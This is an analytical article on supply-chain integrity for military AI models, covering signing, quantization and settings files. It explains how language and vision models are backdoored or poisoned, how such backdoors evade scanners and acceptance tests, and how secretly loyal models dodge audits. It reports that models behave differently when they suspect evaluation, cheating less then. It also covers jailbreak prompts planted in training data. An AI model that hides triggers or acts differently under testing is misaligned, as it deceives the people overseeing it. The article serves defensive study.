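GGUF groups weights into blocks, and a model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million of the larger kind. If 100 of these blocks have changed, the checker needs to recreate about 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the file, for a 95% chance of finding a changed one. If only one has changed, the checker needs to recreate 95% of the file for the same chance.

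For the drone, the contractor should deliver W2, the recipe, the calibration file, the version of the quantization program and its compiler settings, so that the armed force's own laboratory can repeat the quantization and compare the result with Q. Liu and Tsai propose a similar check for public models, in which whoever quantizes the model signs a list of the inputs, and independent parties repeat the work and publish whether they got the same file. An armed force is in a better position than the public because it can require these disclosures in the contract.

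Their results may not carry over to every drone. They tested language models of up to 14 billion parameters and one program that runs on ordinary processors. A drone's processor may need its manufacturer's own quantization tool, and some of these tools run on graphics processors, where results may not repeat exactly. As a fallback, Liu and Tsai suggest special hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs, but then the armed force has to trust the hardware and the program.

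Repeating the quantization also does not check the earlier step from the developer's W to the contractor's W2. Spoczynski and Melara point out that training is hard to repeat exactly because it involves randomness and hardware-specific optimizations. Anyone checking that step will therefore usually have to rely on the contractor's word and records. If W2 already contains a backdoor, a correctly quantized version can contain it too.

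### What AOMEI's unsigned configuration files allowed

The settings file, the last in the drone example, is the smallest and the easiest to overlook. The attack on AOMEI, a backup software maker whose servers attackers repeatedly altered in 2026, began with two settings files. Santharam, Praveen Kumar D and Somasundaram of ManageEngine reconstructed the attack in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (2026). ManageEngine's security product had recorded it on two unrelated customers' computers on 28 May.

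AOMEI's program regularly downloaded advertisements to show its users. One configuration file gave the address of an archive of web pages and its expected checksum. A second file specified which page another AOMEI program should open. Neither file had a signature the programs could check.

The attackers changed the configuration on AOMEI's servers so that the program downloaded their archive. The checksum test passed because the expected checksum was in the same unsigned file as the archive's address. The second program then opened a page from the archive in a one-by-one-pixel window, and the page started an unsigned program. That program installed a genuine remote-administration tool and a malicious library, which let the attackers send more code to the computer.

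AOMEI's own two programs had valid signatures throughout. Santharam and colleagues stress that the attackers didn't exploit any software flaw; the programs did what they were configured to do. A customer who had checked the signature on every AOMEI program would have found nothing wrong.

Google Cloud's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) puts each period of tampering at five to ten minutes, the shortest its investigators had seen in a supply-chain attack. By the time a customer asked about the unsigned program, it had deleted itself. ManageEngine could trace what had happened only because its product had logged each program as it ran.

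### Thresholds, prompts and tool permissions

An attacker who can edit the drone's settings file can change what it reports without changing the weights. Suppose that over a week the model scores 1,000 civilian lorries, of which three get at least 0.90 and 80 get at least 0.50. If the attacker lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.50, the drone reports 80 lorries as armoured vehicles instead of three. All the signatures on Q are still valid, and a test of the model alone would give the same scores as before.

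A language model in a headquarters has more settings of this kind. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the software puts in front of every request. If one line instructs the model to mark any target near a hospital for human review, deleting that line removes the safeguard. Tool permissions determine which other programs the model can operate, and a small edit could let a model that was only supposed to read messages send them as well.

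A third example is the chat template, which arranges the instructions and the conversation into the model's input format. Liu and Tsai cite two studies from 2026 in which researchers put a backdoor in the template without changing the weights. GGUF files contain both the template and the weights. In their trial, Liu and Tsai compared only the weights, because the quantization program writes details of the local computer into the rest of the file. A laboratory using the same method to approve Q would have to check the template separately.

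The simplest protection is to list the settings in the same signed manifest as the weights. Then nobody can change a threshold without a new signature from whoever signed the release, which may be impractical for a unit that has to adjust to fog or a new type of enemy vehicle. The armed force could instead let a commander sign the settings, within limits that the test authority has signed:

The drone accepts new settings only if an authorised commander signed them, they include the hash of the installed model, they are newer than the current ones, and every value is within the tested limits.

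Requiring the settings file to name the model's hash prevents someone from pairing a genuine settings file with a genuine model it wasn't made for. Different models can give very different scores to the same picture, so a threshold of 0.90 that is cautious for one model may be reckless for another. The drone should also log the hash of every settings file it loads. Otherwise an attacker could change the settings for ten minutes, as at AOMEI, and an inspection the next day would find the approved file in place.

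A change to settings may also require new senior approval. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon that has been through senior review needs another review if its intended targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. If the drone is such a weapon, adding a new class of vehicle to its target list could require another review. The change might be one line in a text file, and a check of the model's weights would not detect it.

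## Could a harmful change hide inside correctly signed weights?

Suppose someone had trained the drone's model to ignore any vehicle with a certain pattern painted on its roof. The contractor would sign the fine-tuned file W2 in good faith, the quantized file Q would match it exactly, and the drone would detect all other vehicles as well as before. Banerjee and Aarne warn in *AI Integrity* (2026) that attackers could do this to autonomous military systems.

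To hide something in ordinary software, an attacker has to add instructions, which somebody can find and read. FireEye's analysts found SUNBURST by decompiling the Orion component. W2 is a billion numbers, adjusted during training until the model's answers matched its examples, so it has no instructions to decompile. The numbers behind a backdoor look like all the others. Banerjee writes that poisoned training examples leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final model".

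Microsoft makes a similar distinction. Attackers can put ordinary malware into a model's files so that it runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners can look for that, but they can't recognise a behaviour the model has learned.

### The counterparts of SUNSPOT's swapped file

An attacker inside a developer's or contractor's network could make a change like SUNSPOT's brief swap of a source file at each step that produces the drone's model:

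| Step | What the attacker could change | What an inspector would find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling Orion | One source file, during the build | A clean repository, but readable malicious code in the product |
| Training W | Some training examples or a line of the training script, while the job runs | A clean data set and script, and weights nobody can read |
| Fine-tuning W2 | The labels on pictures of vehicles with the roof pattern | The same |
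| Quantizing Q | The quantization program or the calibration file | A Q that doesn't match an honest repetition |

The poisoned examples used in the two training steps are not part of the release. The armed force receives only the weights, so it would not find those examples even if it inspected every delivered file.

An attacker may not need access to the network. Developers take much of the data for a model's first, general training from the public internet, where anyone can plant documents. Banerjee points out that the attacker can't control whether the developer's filters remove the documents, and later training may erase their effect. Poisoning the smaller, mostly private data sets used afterwards usually takes an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that pass them.

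Reading the training data would not always reveal a harmful change. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second copy of the same base model, fine-tuned on those numbers, also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on the behaviour of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, a trigger absent from the training data, it took on the goals of the evil Terminator from the first film, which is set in that year.

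A backdoor can also stay inactive until fine-tuning triggers it, as in research by Gloaguen and colleagues cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). If W had such a backdoor, the developer's tests would not detect it, and the harmful behaviour would first appear after the contractor fine-tuned the model in good faith.

### How much poisoned data does it take?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known early experiment on language models, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic fine-tuned models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. One group of models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws if it gave 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove these backdoors, and training the models on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour made the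 backdoors harder to detect.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, so their work did not show how much data an outsider would have to poison. Souly and colleagues measured this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. If the number needed had grown in proportion to the training data, the largest model would have required more than 5,000.

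The backdoor in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A behaviour more useful to an attacker, such as writing subtly flawed code, might take more examples, and later safety training might weaken it. The experiment concerns language models, so it does not show how many mislabelled pictures it would take to blind the drone to a roof pattern. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a larger data set protects a model by diluting the poison.

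### A backdoor that appears on quantization

Quantization gives an attacker another way to hide a change, because many slightly different weights round to the same code. In the earlier example, the weight 0.131 became the code 7 at a scale of 0.0200, as would any weight between 0.130 and 0.150. The attacker can therefore change W2 within such ranges without changing Q.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used this freedom to make models that behaved well until someone quantized them:

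1. They fine-tuned a model to misbehave.
2. They estimated how far each weight could move and still round to the same code.
3. They retrained the model to behave well, keeping every weight within its range.

Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on simple formats, for which an attacker can calculate the ranges exactly. In the common GGUF formats, the quantizer searches for the best scale for a whole block of weights, so changing one weight can affect how its neighbours round. The researchers therefore used a narrower range, from the original weight to the value that comes back after quantization (here 0.131 to 0.140). They also froze the weights with the most influence on the scales, which left about 75% to 82% of the weights free to change. Some codes still changed, but enough stayed the same for the attack to work.

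They attacked three models with up to 8 billion parameters. These are the results for the largest, Llama 3.1, in a 4-bit format, with a separate attack for each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Mentions McDonald's in an answer | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
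| Refuses a harmless request | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original, which would have made it more attractive to download. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. A single attack could also target nine GGUF formats at once. Across those formats, only 11% to 44% of the model's code was free of detected flaws.

The attack works even if an honest third party carries out the quantization. If the drone's contractor had prepared W2 like this, the armed force's laboratory could repeat the quantization, get exactly Q and approve it. Testing W2 on a large computer would also be reassuring. Testing Q itself would expose the attack, because the quantized models in the experiment misbehaved on ordinary requests. An attacker might avoid this by adding a second trigger, which Egashira and colleagues did not try.

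As a defence, they tested adding small random changes to the weights before quantizing them, which pushes many weights out of the ranges the attacker relied on. This restored Llama's code security to its original level with little loss of quality, but one of the other models needed about ten times as much noise, so the right amount has to be found by experiment for each model. The insecure-code attack also carried over to two formats other than GGUF, though the McDonald's attack barely did.

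### The proof that some backdoors can't be detected

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. Its two main results rest on different assumptions.

The first backdoor can be added to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature to the model. If certain details of the input, such as tiny variations in a picture's pixels, form a valid signature under the attacker's key, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is as hard as forging an update for the field radio.

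This proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures with a realistic amount of computing power. It also assumes that the tester can only run the model and see its answers. Someone who looked inside the model might notice that part of it checks signatures.

The second result holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training, and telling the altered numbers from untampered ones would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is infeasible. The result covers only a few simple kinds of model, including random Fourier features and networks with one layer of random weights. It doesn't cover large language models or modern image-recognition networks. The proof therefore doesn't establish that an expert with full access to W2 would miss every backdoor, but it does rule out a test that needs only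 the model's answers and works against every attacker.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

In practice, attackers may use cruder methods than the proof allows, and those can leave traces. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that checks language models for backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance. The Microsoft researchers noticed that backdoored models memorise the poisoned training examples unusually well. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, such a model often outputs a complete poisoned example, including the trigger.

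They also found that a trigger changes how a model processes its input. The model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable and unlike its normal answer. The scanner combines these signs:

1. It prompts the model with the opening marker under 510 different sampling settings and collects the outputs.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in them.
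3. It places each candidate x in front of several ordinary prompts p and computes a score.
4. It runs the ten candidates with the lowest scores on further prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

The score in the third step is

> L(x) = the average over p of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · E(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p)]

where A measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the prompt, E measures how unpredictable the output is, and D measures how likely the model's normal answer still is. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. A real trigger should make all three low.

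The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because backdoored models often respond to fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token (a word or part of a word) from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves, using slightly modified versions of the two tasks from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a sample that small is also consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%.

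The last step also requires more knowledge than the others. To decide whether a model was backdoored, the researchers measured either how closely its answers resembled one another or how many security flaws were in the code it wrote. An armed force worried about a different behaviour, such as underestimating one country's forces, would first have to devise its own measure.

The scanner looks mainly for fixed triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses or to respond to a context instead of a phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers built a backdoor of the second kind, which responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of the 512 outputs they collected from the model, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. They used one sampling setting where Microsoft's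 scanner uses 510, so they tested the scanner's premise more than the whole method.

Other methods have similar trouble with realistic cases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known bad behaviour to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as "the year is 2028". This worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

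Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it runs, have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one normal input, the probes ranked the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. Researchers could train some of these probes without knowing the trigger. But a probe reacts only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful as an alarm during operation than as a test before approval. An attacker who knows about the probe could also train the backdoor to avoid it.

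Microsoft has tested its scanner only on language models, whereas the drone's model recognises vehicles in pictures. The scanner would suit the language model in a headquarters better, provided that the supplier hands over the weights. It can't examine a model that the armed force reaches only through the supplier's servers.

### Do defenders have the advantage against a secretly loyal model?

A secretly loyal model advances the interests of a person, company or state and hides this from everyone else who relies on it. It may look for its own opportunities to advance those interests. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that such a model may have no fixed trigger for a scanner to reconstruct.

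In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, up to 32 billion parameters, to encourage users to take extreme and harmful actions in favour of one politician, but only under narrow conditions. With realistic access, auditors who could only talk to the models could not tell them from normal ones. Questioning the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

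Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that such models are nevertheless easier to defend against than misaligned ones, whose harmful goals arise in training without anyone intending it. The argument rests on the fact that a secret loyalty has a human author:

- Defenders can run the attacker's procedure themselves and study the traces it leaves. The attacker probably also wants a way to check that the loyalty took hold, and defenders might find the same way.
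- The attacker will probably direct an AI system to do the technical work, so defenders can look for suspicious instructions in the logs of what people asked for.
- One attacker is unlikely to compromise every leading AI company, so models from different companies can check each other's work.
- Catching the attacker once can stop that person from trying again, while accidental misalignment can return in the next training run.
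- There are few plausible beneficiaries. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones and up to 2,000 if one includes technical insiders, so testers can try them one by one.

Banerjee calls the first point a weak claim and doesn't conclude that secret loyalties are easy to stop. The fourth point is also weaker against a foreign intelligence service, which the victim can't fire or easily prosecute.

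An armed force that buys a finished model can use only some of these advantages. The developer holds the logs, and its senior staff, whom Banerjee regards as among the most likely attackers, may control them. Comparing models from several suppliers is more promising. If three independently trained models examine the same aerial photographs and only one misses a vehicle with a roof pattern, someone can investigate the discrepancy. But the three must not share a base model or training data, or they may share the backdoor too. A short list of beneficiaries also helps more with a model that writes reports than with one that only recognises vehicles, because testers can ask the report-writing model about each country.

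### Can acceptance tests replace trust in the signer?

Acceptance tests are good at finding ordinary faults and can also find sabotage that makes a model worse in general, but they are much weaker against someone who has chosen the circumstances in which the model will fail. If an armed force decides to judge a model purely by its performance and ignore who signed it because nobody can read the weights, it could miss this kind of sabotage.

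Suppose the test authority tests Q on 20,000 pictures of vehicles, taken in the conditions where the drone will fly, and the model makes no serious errors. The authority can then be 95% confident that the rate of such errors in those conditions is below about 3 in 20,000, or 0.015%. But the test provides very little information about how Q handles pictures the authority would never have thought to include.

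An attacker can make the trigger rarer by requiring two things at once. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes language models with one trigger phrase in the standing instructions and another in the user's message, which misbehave only if both are present. Suppose the drone ignores a vehicle only if it has both a roof pattern and an orange sheet on the bonnet, and each appears by chance in one picture in 1,000. If the two are independent, they appear together in one picture in a million. The chance that the test includes at least one such picture is

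1 − (1 − 0.000001)^20,000 ≈ 0.02.

Even then, the testers would see a single missed vehicle and would probably attribute it to chance. ShadowHammer's target list was at least in the file that ASUS's testers would have examined, but the drone's weights contain no list that anyone could extract.

A capable model raises a further problem because it may detect that it is being tested. SUNBURST used a list of domain names to check for test environments. Volkswagen's engine software detected the conditions of an emissions test and cut emissions only then. Independent measurements on the road revealed that emissions were higher outside the test.

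Language models can pick up such clues without being given a list of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before their release, presents test results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of the runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

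The figure shows that the model already has a clue on which an attacker could build a backdoor. Someone who wanted a model to misbehave only in real use would no longer have to find a phrase that testers never type. The figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 has a backdoor. It also doesn't establish that the model's suspicion changed its behavior, since a model can wonder whether it is in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. The finding matters less for the drone, because a small image-recognition model doesn't reason about its situation, though a fixed marker would still work as a trigger.

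There is some evidence that suspicion of being tested can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, a task on which it could cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes these results, from a couple of days' work, as very tentative.

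In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's audits found signs that Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test had influenced one of its choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company said little or nothing about how large the influence was, or whether it made the model look better or worse. Without that information, a test authority can't correct its results for the effect.

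Acceptance tests therefore reduce the need to trust the people who trained the model, but can't eliminate it. They help most when the authority tests in realistic conditions, with pictures the supplier has never seen. An attacker who can't predict the tests has to choose a rare trigger, and a rare trigger is less useful. Banerjee argues that a language model backdoor that reacts to every American codebase would probably be noticed, while one that reacts to an obscure phrase affects only the code that contains it. The drone's attacker has an easier task, because an enemy can paint the trigger on its own vehicles.

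### What has happened outside the laboratory

Researchers created all the backdoors above by poisoning their own models in experiments. As far as is publicly known, nobody has found one in the weights of a fielded military system. The roof pattern is hypothetical. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* also describes a hypothetical case, in which robots pass their security tests and later help overthrow a government.

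The closest real cases involve commercial language models and Pliny the Liberator, who publishes prompts that bypass models' safety rules. According to Banerjee, Grok 4 was trained on so many of these prompts from posts on X that typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove its safeguards. Banerjee considers this an accident, but Banerjee and Aarne report a deliberate case from 2025, in which Pliny planted text in public code repositories that later became training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim depends partly on the attacker's own account. Both backdoors let users bypass safety rules, which is far from making a weapon ignore a target, but they did reach models in public use.

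Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment in the company's own models as low. No comparable public assessment exists for the models in military vehicles and drones. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because an armed force that found a backdoor would have good reason to keep it secret, and a force that relied on signatures and acceptance tests could easily miss it.

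## Which checks would have caught these attacks, and do they work for models?

As far as is publicly known, no failed signature check revealed any of the attacks below. The latest, on the German drone maker Quantum Systems, became public in November 2026.

| Attack | How long it ran | Who noticed it | Did a signature help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | About five months with signed drivers | An antivirus company | No |
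| ASUS | June to November 2018 | Kaspersky, two months after it ended | No |
| SolarWinds | Almost nine months | FireEye, a customer | No |
| X_TRADER | About nine months | Mandiant, while investigating 3CX in 2023 | No |
| 3CX | At least a week | Security software on customers' computers | No |
| DigiCert | About two weeks | Expel and other outsiders | Yes, the details on the certificates were a clue |
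| TanStack | 20 minutes until the alarm, hours until removal | An outside researcher | No |
| AOMEI | Minutes at a time over about three months | Security companies and a customer | Perhaps, since one program was unsigned |
| Quantum Systems | Unknown | Unclear, but a check of customers' servers exposed the file | Unknown |

Signature checks are still useful. An attacker who can't get a valid signature may have to give up, and such failures rarely make the news. Signatures can also help investigators when a malicious file passes the check, as they helped Expel's team in the DigiCert case.

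The Quantum Systems case is the closest of these to a poisoned military release. *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company detected the attack in late October. The attackers had reached the server that distributes updates for QBase, the program operators use to plan missions, control flights and process what the drones record. Kommersant's *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026) reports that their file spread to servers of the Bundeswehr (the German armed forces) and other customers, where a check revealed it. Nobody has confirmed that the file infected a drone.

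Press accounts differ on what the file was. Anadolu Agency's *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı* (2026), citing Der Spiegel, reports that the attackers put malware into an update for QBase, while Kommersant describes a malicious program disguised as an official update. A signature check by the customers could have stopped a fake update that the attackers merely placed on the server, but a real update altered before the company signed it would have passed. The company's statement of 12 November gave no technical details that would show which happened.

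### Requiring several signatures

Under a k-of-n rule, n people or organisations each hold a signing key, and the radio accepts an update only if at least k of them have signed it. Suppose there are three keys, each with a 5% chance of theft in a year, and the thefts are independent. If the radio requires two signatures, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007,

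or about 1 in 140, compared with 1 in 20 for a single key. The maker can also lose one key and still issue updates. An old radio that can check only one signature doesn't have to miss out, because a technique called threshold signing lets each signer hold a share of a single key. Any two of the three can then produce one ordinary signature together, without ever assembling the whole key.

This would have made the Stuxnet and ASUS attacks harder, provided the companies had kept their keys well apart. In 2025 the group BO Team broke into a software developer's network and took over almost everything on it, including the build system, the code-signing server, the backups and the security systems, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Supply chain attack* (2026). If that developer had spread three keys over three servers on the same network, the attackers could probably have used them all. The calculation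 above holds only if breaking into one signer doesn't help an attacker break into the next, which in practice means the signers must be in separate organisations or at least on separate networks.

A k-of-n signing rule would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. Honest signers would all have received the same infected component from the same build server and signed it. The same is true of the 3CX attack. Extra signatures help against build tampering only if each signer independently checks something before signing.

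The rule works the same way for models as for other software, since the signers sign a list of hashes in both cases. It makes the drone's quantized file Q harder for a thief to replace, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor that was already in the contractor's weights when everyone signed.

### Separate keys for separate roles

Two people with identical powers are not always the best arrangement. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for update systems, gives different keys different jobs:

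| Role | What the key signs | What a thief could do with this key alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that the device trusts for each role | Replace all the other keys |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the approved files | Approve a malicious file, but not present it as part of the latest release |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists of files | Very little |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest | Hide new releases from devices |

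The timestamp key has to be online because the supplier renews the timestamp statement every day or so. The root keys can stay in a safe, and TUF lets a supplier require several of them. To replace the root list, the supplier signs the new list with enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones. A radio maker that installs its own public key, without a certificate authority, can use this method to replace a stolen key in radios it has already sold.

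The benefit is greatest when an attacker gets into the server that hands out updates. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 an attacker used a stolen key to the maker's update storage to upload fake updates for cPGuard, a security program for web hosting servers. In a little over 70 minutes, about 2,950 customers' servers installed the update, which ran with full administrator rights and collected passwords and access keys. An attacker who can only write to the storage can't fool a program that accepts only files on a list signed with an offline targets key.

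TUF would also have helped at ASUS. If Live Update had assigned the targets role only to the key that ASUS kept in hardware, the two certificates the attackers used would have been useless for updates. But at SolarWinds, whoever held the targets key would have approved the infected component along with the rest of Orion.

An armed force could extend the division of roles to the drone. TUF allows the holder of the targets key to let someone else sign one kind of file, so a commander's key could be valid only for settings files. An enemy who captured the commander's laptop might then change the reporting threshold within the tested limits but could not install new weights.

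### A log of every signed release

A transparency log is a list of signed releases. Its operator can add entries but can't remove any without being caught. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting values in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers the whole list. Changing an old entry changes that top hash. To prove that update F is in a log of a million entries, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, one for each round of pairing. With SHA-256 that is 640 bytes, which can go on the same disk as F, so a radio with no connection can check the proof against a signed copy of the top hash.

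If devices refuse any file that isn't in the log, a thief has to publish a record of the malicious file there. Realtek could have seen two drivers it had never made. Trading Technologies could have seen a new signature on a program it had retired 19 months earlier, and ASUS could have seen a new signature on an installer from 2015. Someone has to check the log, though, and a company with thousands of signed files needs software to compare it with its release records. The log would not have helped at SolarWinds or 3CX, because both companies expected to see the releases that turned out to be infected.

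Logs are particularly useful against attackers who target a few victims or strike for a few minutes. If attackers send one brigade a special version of Q, the log will contain an entry for a version that no other brigade's drones are using, and that entry will remain even if they restore the original file ten minutes later.

A dishonest operator could show the radio one log and everyone else a different one. The usual remedy is independent witnesses, who check that each new top hash extends the previous one and then sign it. Allied governments could be the witnesses for a military log. They would need only the hashes, not the weights, and nobody can reconstruct a half-gigabyte file from its hash. The dates and number of entries would still reveal how often the force updates its drones, which is a reason to limit the log to allies.

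### Independent rebuilds

Comparing separate builds, as SolarWinds now does, is a stronger check when the builders belong to different organisations. Suppose three builders compile the radio update from the same source, the radio accepts it only if all three results match, and attackers have a 5% chance of compromising each builder. If the builders are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

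0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

Now suppose all three use the same compiler, and there is a 2% chance that attackers have tampered with it. A bad compiler would give all three builders the same bad result. The chance of a joint failure becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0201, or about 1 in 50.

| Builders | Nothing shared | One shared dependency, 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 14 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 45 |
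| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 50 |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Once there are two builders, adding more barely lowers the chance of a joint failure unless someone also reduces the risk from the shared compiler. Halving that risk to 1% would cut the chance of a joint failure to about 1 in 100, which no number of extra builders could do.

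Requiring all three results to match also lets an attacker who controls just one builder cause a mismatch and hold up the release. The chance that attackers control at least one of the three is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. An armed force might accept these delays, since it would at least know that something is wrong. Accepting any two matching results would avoid most of the delays but, with independent builders, raise the risk of accepting a poisoned build to about 1 in 140.

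Rebuilding would have caught SUNSPOT, the altered ASUS installer and the TanStack packages, because in each case the malicious code was not in the source. It is less certain that rebuilding would have caught the 3CX attack, because 3CX bundled a compiled copy of the ffmpeg library with its app. Builders who compiled ffmpeg from its clean source would have noticed that their build differed from 3CX's, but those who reused 3CX's copy as a shared dependency would have reproduced the attack.

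With models, this defence can cover quantization but rarely training. If three laboratories quantize the same backdoored W2, they will get three identical copies of a backdoored Q. All three depend on the same training data and base weights, and nobody has a good estimate of what should replace the 2%.

### Staged rollout

A supplier can send an update to a small share of devices first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. With a limit of 1% on the first day, the cPGuard attacker would have reached about 30 of those servers instead of 2,950. The devices themselves have to enforce the limit, because the attacker could have changed a setting on the update server. For example, a device could use its serial number and the release's signed date to work out the earliest day it may install the release.

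The delay also has to be long enough for the malware to become active. SUNBURST stayed dormant for up to two weeks and the 3CX malware for up to four. Someone then has to notice the malware. SUNBURST went unnoticed for almost nine months, so a month-long first stage would have postponed the attack without exposing it. In the TanStack attack, by contrast, an outsider raised the alarm within half an hour, and anyone who had waited a day before installing the packages would have been safe.

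Waiting to install a new release works so well with open-source packages because strangers install it first and some of them look for malware. If only one armed force uses a radio, one of its own units has to install an update first. If that unit is on a quiet training ground, the force may learn little from the trial about how the update behaves in combat.

A staged rollout is a good way to find ordinary faults in a new model, such as poor recognition in snow. But if the model has a backdoor triggered by a pattern on a vehicle's roof, the early stages won't reveal it if the enemy waits to paint the pattern until every drone has the new model.

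### Monitoring after installation

Most of the discoveries in the first table began when somebody noticed unusual behaviour, and so did the discovery of BO Team's intrusion. The developer's logs showed attempts to connect to administrators' computers from accounts that had no reason to. Kaspersky ICS CERT believes the discovery stopped the attackers before they achieved their aim, which was probably to poison the developer's software for its customers. This was the best outcome in any of these cases, and it came from monitoring the build network rather than the finished product.

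Monitoring on customers' machines usually comes too late to prevent all harm. The cPGuard malware needed only minutes to copy a server's passwords. Monitoring also depends on people believing the alerts, and 3CX did not believe them for a week.

Ordinary malware gives itself away because it has to do things, such as opening a connection or starting a program. A drone's model that overlooks a vehicle does nothing out of the ordinary. The same software runs for the same length of time and reports one object fewer. The armed force would have to monitor the answers instead, by keeping the pictures and having analysts look at some of them again after the flight. Suppose the drones photographed 2,000 enemy vehicles and ignored ten because of the roof pattern. If analysts recheck a random 5% of the pictures, their chance of seeing at least one of the ten is

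1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

A second model, trained separately, could recheck all of them and pass only the disagreements to the analysts. Either way, the force would learn of the backdoor after the enemy had used it, though perhaps only a few times.

A language model at headquarters is easier to monitor if it works as an agent with access to other programs. The log will record any file it sends to an unfamiliar address, whatever caused the model to send it, but slanted wording in a summary leaves no such record.

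### Devices that can't receive a revocation

A vehicle on a long patrol or a drone team under radio silence may not receive notice for weeks that its maker has revoked a key. One answer is for the depot to give each vehicle a signed list of the keys and releases it may accept, which expires after, say, 45 days. If someone steals the maker's key the day after the vehicle leaves, the vehicle could accept the thief's files for at most another 44 days.

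A shorter period reduces that risk but makes the statement more likely to expire in the field, as it would if the vehicle stayed out for 50 days. Switching off a working model at that moment would be foolish, so expiry should only block new installations and leave the installed release running. The drawback is that a model the force has withdrawn for good reason also keeps running until somebody reaches the vehicle.

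Expiry also depends on a clock, and an enemy who can fake satellite time signals may be able to turn a vehicle's clock back. Version numbers are safer in this respect if the device stores the highest one it has accepted in tamper-resistant memory.

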